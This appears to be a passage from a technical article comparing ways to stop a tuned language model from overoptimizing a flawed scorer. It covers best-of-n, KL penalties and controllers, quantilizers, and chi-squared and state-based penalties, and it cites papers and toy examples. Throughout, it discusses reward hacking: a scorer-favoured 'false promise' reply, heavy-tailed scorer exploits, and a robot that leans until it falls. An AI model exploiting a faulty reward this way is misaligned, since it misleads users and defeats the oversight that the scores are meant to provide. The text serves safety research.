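Best-of-n also limits how much more likely any output can become, regardless of the scorer. It can return a threat only if one of the n drafts is a threat, so no event becomes more than n times as likely as under the imitator. At n = 16, a one-in-a-million flaw appears in at most 16 of every million replies, even if the scorer overrates it by 10 points. With the same error, the exact tilt at w = 2 would produce the flaw 99.8% of the time.

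On average, best-of-n is very close to an exact tilt applied to the ranks. At the same average rank, it is at most 0.023 nats further from the imitator than the tilt is, with the largest gap at n = 3. Khalaf and colleagues' version, best-of-Poisson, comes closer. It draws one reply plus a Poisson-distributed number of extras with mean μ, then keeps the best. They calculated a gap of at most 0.007 nats when scores are uniformly distributed, as ranks are. An engineer can adjust the strength smoothly because μ can take any positive value. No event becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as under the imitator.

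A method can be close to a tilt on average and still treat rare acts differently. In the customer-service example, best-of-4 and a raw-score tilt at w = 1.57 have the same average score.

| Method | Standard apology | Careful fix | False promise | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt, w = 1.57 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Best-of-4 | 24% | 72% | 3.9% | 0.45 |

The exact tilt reaches this score with the smallest possible KL divergence, but it produces false promises more than twice as often as best-of-4. Best-of-4 also produces careful fixes more often than the exact tilt can at any weight, since the tilt's rate peaks at 63%.

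Soft best-of-n, which picks among its n drafts with odds proportional to exp(w · r), can be much milder than its weight suggests when n is small. At w = 5 the exact tilt makes false promises 83% of the time, while soft best-of-4 cannot exceed 3.9% at any weight, because that is how often four drafts include one. For rewards between 0 and R, no reply becomes more than

n · exp(wR) / (n + exp(wR) − 1)

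times as likely, which never exceeds either n or exp(wR). With w = 5, R = 1 and n = 16, the limit is 14.5 instead of 148.

This protection applies to each choice separately, not to a whole conversation or document. A system that picks the best of four drafts for each of ten paragraphs could make a particular document up to 4^10 (about a million) times as likely as it would be under the imitator alone. Best-of-n can still overoptimize a faulty scorer if the imitator often produces replies that the scorer misjudges.

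### Training that stops short or cannot arrive

Reinforcement learning starts from the imitator and moves toward the tilt in small steps. The earlier proof that the tilt is the best policy also gives the remaining distance. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that the model's shortfall in penalized reward equals β times its KL divergence to the tilted distribution. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.05 means the model is 0.5 nats from the target. At β = 0.001, the same shortfall could mean 50 nats. With the high nominal weights common in practice, training can look almost finished while the model is still far from the target.

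Stopping early often makes a model safer than its weight suggests. Training reinforces only what the model actually writes, so a flaw that never appears earns no reward. A one-in-a-million flaw has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 replies to a prompt. This protection may fail if the model learns a similar trick on other prompts where it is more common. A partly trained model also isn't equivalent to a tilt with a lower weight, because the feedback loop that favours common answers may already have removed much of its variety.

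Sometimes the network cannot represent the target distribution, however long it trains. Dymetman shows this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a checker accepts the sequence if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model has access only to the previous symbol, so it generates the third without access to the first.

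The exact tilt would approach the base model restricted to the nine passing sequences. The restricted network can pass more easily by repeating whatever it has just written. At w = 5 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at weights of 10 or more it nearly always writes 000. Under the exact tilt, the other six passing sequences would have about 49% of the probability.

The three repetitive sequences have a combined base probability of about 18%. The exact tilt at w = 5 could make them at most 2.8 times as likely, but the trained network makes them more than five times as likely, which exceeds the limit on how much more likely rare acts can become. As the weight rises, passing the check matters more relative to staying close to the base, and this network can pass reliably only by concentrating its probability on a few sequences. The problem is therefore not just that the penalty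 was too weak at one particular weight.

A network of the same kind can cover the target better, but then its outputs often fail the check. The version that minimizes forward KL from the target passes only about 39% of the time. Real language models condition on all the preceding text, so they don't have this limitation. But Dymetman notes that for some simple checkers, no standard language model can match the filtered distribution.

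Collapse also occurs in full-sized training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports that accuracy dropped abruptly after long periods of apparent success. This happened in two families of language models and under five training recipes, one with a KL penalty. An exact tilt toward correct answers can only raise the chance of a correct answer, so the target can't explain such a drop.

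### Penalties that do something else

Training programs usually use the words the model writes to estimate the KL divergence. Let q be the trained model's probability for a word and p the original model's. Three common estimates are log(q/p), half the square of log(q/p), and p/q − 1 + log(q/p). A programmer can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and this choice can change the penalty's effect.

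*A Comedy of Estimators* examines the first and third estimates. Subtracting log(q/p) from the reward gives the right penalty. Adding the same expression to the loss gives the ineffective penalty that Tang and Munos found in open-source code. This penalty fails because a model's probabilities must add up to one, so its effects on different words cancel out on average. A developer who sets β = 0.1 this way has a nominal weight of 10 but an actual weight of infinity, plus some extra noise. In the paper's tests of four coefficients, this version made training unstable at 0.1 and 1 for one model and at every value except 0.1 for another. Subtracting the third estimate from the reward caused training to collapse.

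These errors are hard to notice because an estimate can measure the distance correctly and still push the model in the wrong direction. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that adding log(q/p) to the loss gives the right value but the wrong gradient, and that half its square gives the right gradient despite having the wrong value. An engineer charting log(q/p) would see the model's true distance from the original, but the penalty would do nothing to limit it.

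GRPO popularized adding the third estimate to the loss. This version trained stably in the tests, but it penalizes forward KL at each word, which can let a rare mistake with a high score dominate the model's output. The model might never sample the mistake during training, but then the limited search would be preventing this, not the penalty.

Even correct code can fail to optimize the stated objective exactly. Many systems save time by training on text that a slightly older copy of the model wrote. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that none of the versions of the penalty it studied follows the objective's gradient exactly in this setting, although a penalty can still stabilize training.

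### Testing whether the weight is real

Too few drafts or too little training usually makes rare acts less common than the nominal weight allows. A faulty penalty, a network that can't represent the target, or a policy that relies on lucky outcomes can make them more common, and lowering the nominal weight may not help. For example, changing β won't make rare acts less common if the penalty has no effect.

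For a trained language model, an engineer can check part of this directly. If q is the trained model and p the original, the exact tilt requires

log(q(x)/p(x)) = w · r(x) − log Z

for every reply x to a given prompt. Both models can report the probability of any text, so the engineer can plot the left side against the score for many replies. The points should lie on a straight line with slope w. At w = 10, two replies whose scores differ by 0.5 should have log-ratios that differ by 5. If they differ by 2, the weight between those two replies is really 4. If different pairs give very different slopes, no single weight describes the model.

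The engineer should sample replies from both models, because the original still produces some that the trained model almost never produces. The engineer also has to use the original imitator for p, not a reference reset during training. A rare flaw will show up on the plot only if a sampled reply contains it, or if a tester who suspects it writes an example for both models to evaluate.

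## Whether limiting the distance directly works better than setting a weight

When the guidance weight alone doesn't determine how far a model moves from imitation, an engineer can limit that distance directly and use whatever weight keeps the model within the limit. The limit can apply to KL divergence, to how much likelier any output becomes, or to another measure. These limits differ greatly in how well they protect against rare acts.

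### Holding a KL target

The usual tool is a controller that adjusts the KL coefficient during training. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a common version. At each update it computes

e = (KL − target) / target

limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.2 · e. If the model is too far from the base, β rises by up to 4%. A tenfold increase takes about 59 updates, so a fast-moving model can overshoot. The controller in *Pixelis* (2026) also responds to accumulated error and to how quickly the error is changing, which helps it settle sooner. It aims for 0.15 nats per token, or 150 nats over a 1,000-token reply, and lets β range from 0.001 to 100.

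A controller is useful when nobody knows the scale of the rewards. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learns from a reward inferred from how training changed a teacher model. The scale of that reward can't be determined from the teacher's files, so no single coefficient suits every pair of models. The method therefore adjusts the coefficient during training, using the sign of the reward signal instead of a KL target.

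*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes an early controller that set a target distance between each updated policy and the previous one. Like resetting the reference model, this limits the size of each step but not how far the policy can move in total.

A distance target can also push a model further from the imitator. Suppose an imitator passes a pass/fail check 10% of the time. Restricting it to its passing outputs gives a distribution 2.3 nats from the original, and no exact tilt goes further. A controller with a target of 10 nats would keep lowering β until it reached the minimum allowed. Treating the target as a ceiling and setting a sensible minimum for β avoids this.

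### What a KL budget allows

Suppose an act has probability ε under the imitator and s under the tuned policy. Sorting all outputs into "the act" and "everything else" can't increase the KL divergence, so a policy within K nats of the imitator must satisfy

s · log(s/ε) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K

A policy can reach this limit by changing only how often it commits the act. The table gives the largest possible s when ε is one in a million. The last column gives the weight at which an exact tilt would reach that s if the act scored one point above everything else.

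| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability of the act | Weight that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.023% | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.4 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 76% | 15.0 |

A limit of ten nats is therefore far too loose to prevent rare disasters. With rewards from 0 to 1, an exact tilt at w = 5 guarantees the ceiling of 148 in a million, and matching it would require a limit of about 0.0006 nats. Under that limit, an imitator that succeeds 10% of the time could improve only to about 11%, whereas the tilt raises its success rate to 94%.

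The policy with the highest average score under a KL budget is an exponential tilt, at whatever weight uses up the budget. A budget and a weight therefore select from the same family of policies, but a scoring mistake affects them differently. In the earlier example of a flaw overrated by 10 points, the flaw's share jumped from 10% to 90% as the weight rose from 1.16 to 1.60. The same change requires raising a budget from about 1 nat to 12, so an engineer who slightly misjudges the budget gets only a slightly worse result.

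Kwa and colleagues doubt that a cap or target on KL divergence would preserve quality if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. They imagine a policy with three settings: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the scorer, and how severe each exploit is. Severe exploits can add a lot of proxy reward with very little KL divergence. If they contribute 100 points and good answers contribute 2, exploiting the scorer half as often would lose 50 points. Giving up on quality would lose only 2 and leave more of the allowed divergence for more severe exploits, so an optimizer would sacrifice quality first. They offer this as a toy model, not a proof, and it doesn't apply to a scorer whose errors are small and bounded.

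### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed capping the probability ratio instead. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, here the imitator's outputs, by score and picks at random from the top fraction f. This divides the probabilities of the remaining actions by f, so no event becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before. Average harm, if measured by a non-negative number, also grows by at most a factor of 1/f. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), sampling from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as using the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

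The cap limits each output to 1/f times its base probability. A policy therefore gets the highest possible average score by raising the highest-scoring outputs to that limit until the probabilities add up to one.

A developer can build a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 replies from the imitator and picking one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. The top 100 can't contain more threats than the full 1,000, so a threat becomes at most ten times as likely. The developer doesn't need to know the scale of the scores or measure any KL divergence. Best-of-10 has the same cap and needs only ten replies, but its average reply ranks at the 91st percentile of the imitator's output, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer.

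In the customer-service example, a top-10% quantilizer and a tilt at w = 2.4 have the same average score of 1.1.

| Method | Standard apology | Careful fix | False promise | KL (nats) | Cap on any reply's increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, w = 2.4 | 13.7% | 62.5% | 23.7% | 1.01 | 121 times |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.25 | 10 times |

The quantilizer is further from the imitator in KL divergence but makes fewer than half as many false promises.

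The advantage is larger when the fraction suits the task. The imitator gives a reply better than an apology 30% of the time, so a top-30% quantilizer never apologizes and makes the other two replies 3.3 times as common. The next table uses the earlier true values, where a careful fix is worth 1 and an apology 0.

| Harm of a false promise, measured in careful fixes | True value, best tilt | True value, top-30% quantilizer |
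|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The tilt does worse because any weight that removes most of the apologies also favours false promises over fixes. But a small fraction can be dangerous too, since at 1% the quantilizer would make only false promises.

The cap limits good surprises as much as bad ones. A brilliant reply that the imitator gives once in a million times can't appear more than ten times in a million under a top-10% quantilizer. The cap also multiplies across separate decisions. If an agent samples from the top eighth in each of two decisions, a pair of choices can become 64 times as likely. Sampling from the top eighth of all pairs keeps the limit at 8. But over 100 decisions, a total cap of 10 allows an average distance from the imitator of only 0.023 nats per decision. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave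 poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

### When the quantilizer's guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the score and a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −k in human demonstrations, then a quantilizer's average performance is at least

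average score − k/f

With k = 0.01 and f = 0.1, for example, hidden losses can't average more than 0.1. No other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard the actions whose hidden benefits made up for the losses. *When to use quantilization* therefore suggests quantilization for tasks where a modest improvement on people is enough, the score and demonstrations together contain everything important, and the AI won't make large unseen benefits rarer.

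Carey tested the idea in three simulated environments with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a standard reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human recordings. Their true performance was better than that of the reinforcement learning agents in all three environments, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when they learned from the top 1% of recordings. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game, even though pinball was the only environment where the guarantee applied. Small fractions also leave little data to learn from, since 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four.

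*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result, that an agent loses little if it settles at random in one of the states with high observed rewards and only a small share of states have corrupted rewards. Heavy-tailed errors are again a problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, then selecting outputs above an ever higher score eventually gives no better quality than the base. The cap still limits harm, but the selection achieves almost nothing. For example, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ and quality is normally distributed, outputs with a score above 100 are on average only about 0.03 standard deviations better than the base.

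### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an output that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as only 6.9. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(q‖p) = E_q[q(x)/p(x)] − 1

A top-10% quantilizer makes its chosen outputs ten times as likely as they are under the base, so its KL divergence from the base is 2.3 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 9. The table shows what else a limit on each divergence would permit if it were set at these values.

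| Limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million act |
|---|---|
| Probability ratio of at most 10 | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | 20% |

Chi-squared divergence also limits how far a scorer's errors can grow. If the scorer's root-mean-square error on the imitator's outputs is 0.1, its average error on the tuned policy's outputs is at most 0.1 · √(1 + χ²), or 0.32 for the quantilizer. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method on this property. It penalizes both divergences with the same coefficient β. If ρ is the ratio of an output's tuned probability to its base probability, the best policy satisfies

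r(x) = β · (ρ + log ρ) + constant

Some output must have a ratio ρ of 1 or less, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. For that output, ρ + log ρ is at most 1. If scores differ by at most R, ρ + log ρ is at most 1 + R/β for every other output, so ρ never exceeds 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.2, an output's probability can be at most 6 times its base probability, compared with 148 times under a KL penalty alone.

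That comparison makes the new penalty look better than it is, because the penalty also permits less improvement at the same coefficient. For the imitator that passes 10% of the time, an ordinary tilt reaches a 94% pass rate at 1/β = 5, while the combined penalty needs 1/β of about 14. Its ceiling at that setting is about 15, still much lower than the ordinary tilt's 148.

Huang and colleagues give an example with four replies. In a version with specific numbers, the imitator gives a decent reply half the time, a worthless one just under half the time, and each of two rare replies once in 2,000 times. One rare reply is excellent and the other is worthless, but neither appears in the scorer's training data, and the scorer confuses them. The best we can hope for is that the model always gives the decent reply.

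| 1/β | Decent reply, KL penalty | Decent reply, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 94% | 88% |
| 14 | 48% | 99% |
| 50 | Almost never | 99% |

The KL penalty works well here only when its coefficient is within a narrow range, while the combined penalty still works when its coefficient is far off. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated case in which no coefficient makes the KL-based method work well. But their own method still has a best coefficient, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from data because it depends on quantities nobody knows in advance.

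The experiments conflict. Batra and colleagues also tried a chi-squared penalty on their spatial-reasoning model. Its average score was 68.9%, compared with 71.9% without a penalty and 73.7% with KL. On questions about depth, it scored 71.2%, compared with 79.7% with KL. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.01, but the same coefficient can restrain a model much more with chi-squared, so these results are poor evidence of how the two compare when each is well tuned. They do show that switching penalties without changing the coefficient can make a model worse.

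### Limiting where the actions lead

An agent can choose nearly the same actions as the base and end up in a very different state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the program gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions look normal, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

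Their method penalizes differences in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. Suppose the score and the true reward have a correlation of c over the situations the base policy visits. Measured in standard deviations, the improvement in true reward is then at least

(1/c) · (improvement in score − √((1 − c²) · χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a score that improves by 1, true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If the score improves by less than 0.6, the formula guarantees no improvement at all. Using it requires knowing the correlation, and so having some true rewards for the base policy's behaviour.

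The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better. The chatbot has no result in the last row because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for single replies.

| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
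| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a |

Penalizing actions prevented disasters but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Penalizing visits to states as well made a large difference to insulin dosing, where training on the true reward reached −43.4. In the pandemic task, the safe policy fell much further short of training on the true reward, which reached −2.65. Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered less than including the states, and for the chatbot the difference was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

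Each figure comes from the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which a developer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and state-based penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, so a rough guess is less risky. The method also needs a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's, because nobody can compute the divergence directly. That network learns from samples, so it may misjudge a state that both policies have rarely visited.

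Limiting the total KL divergence over a whole episode takes less computation. The divergence between two policies' final states can't exceed the sum of the divergences between their actions at each step. But even 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, which is enough to make an outcome likely when it would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance.

### Choosing the base

All these limits are relative to the base distribution. If an imitator wipes a customer's records once in 1,000 tasks, a top-10% quantilizer may do so as often as once in 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The pessimistic imitator is one possible source. As long as its guarantee holds, a ratio cap of 10 applied to it would also hold relative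 to the person it imitates.

A cap on the ratio lets an engineer do the most important testing before optimization begins. To keep the probability of an act below one in 100,000 with a cap of 10, the engineer has to show that the base model does it less than once in a million times. The result stays valid if someone later replaces the scorer, but it covers only the kinds of request in the test.
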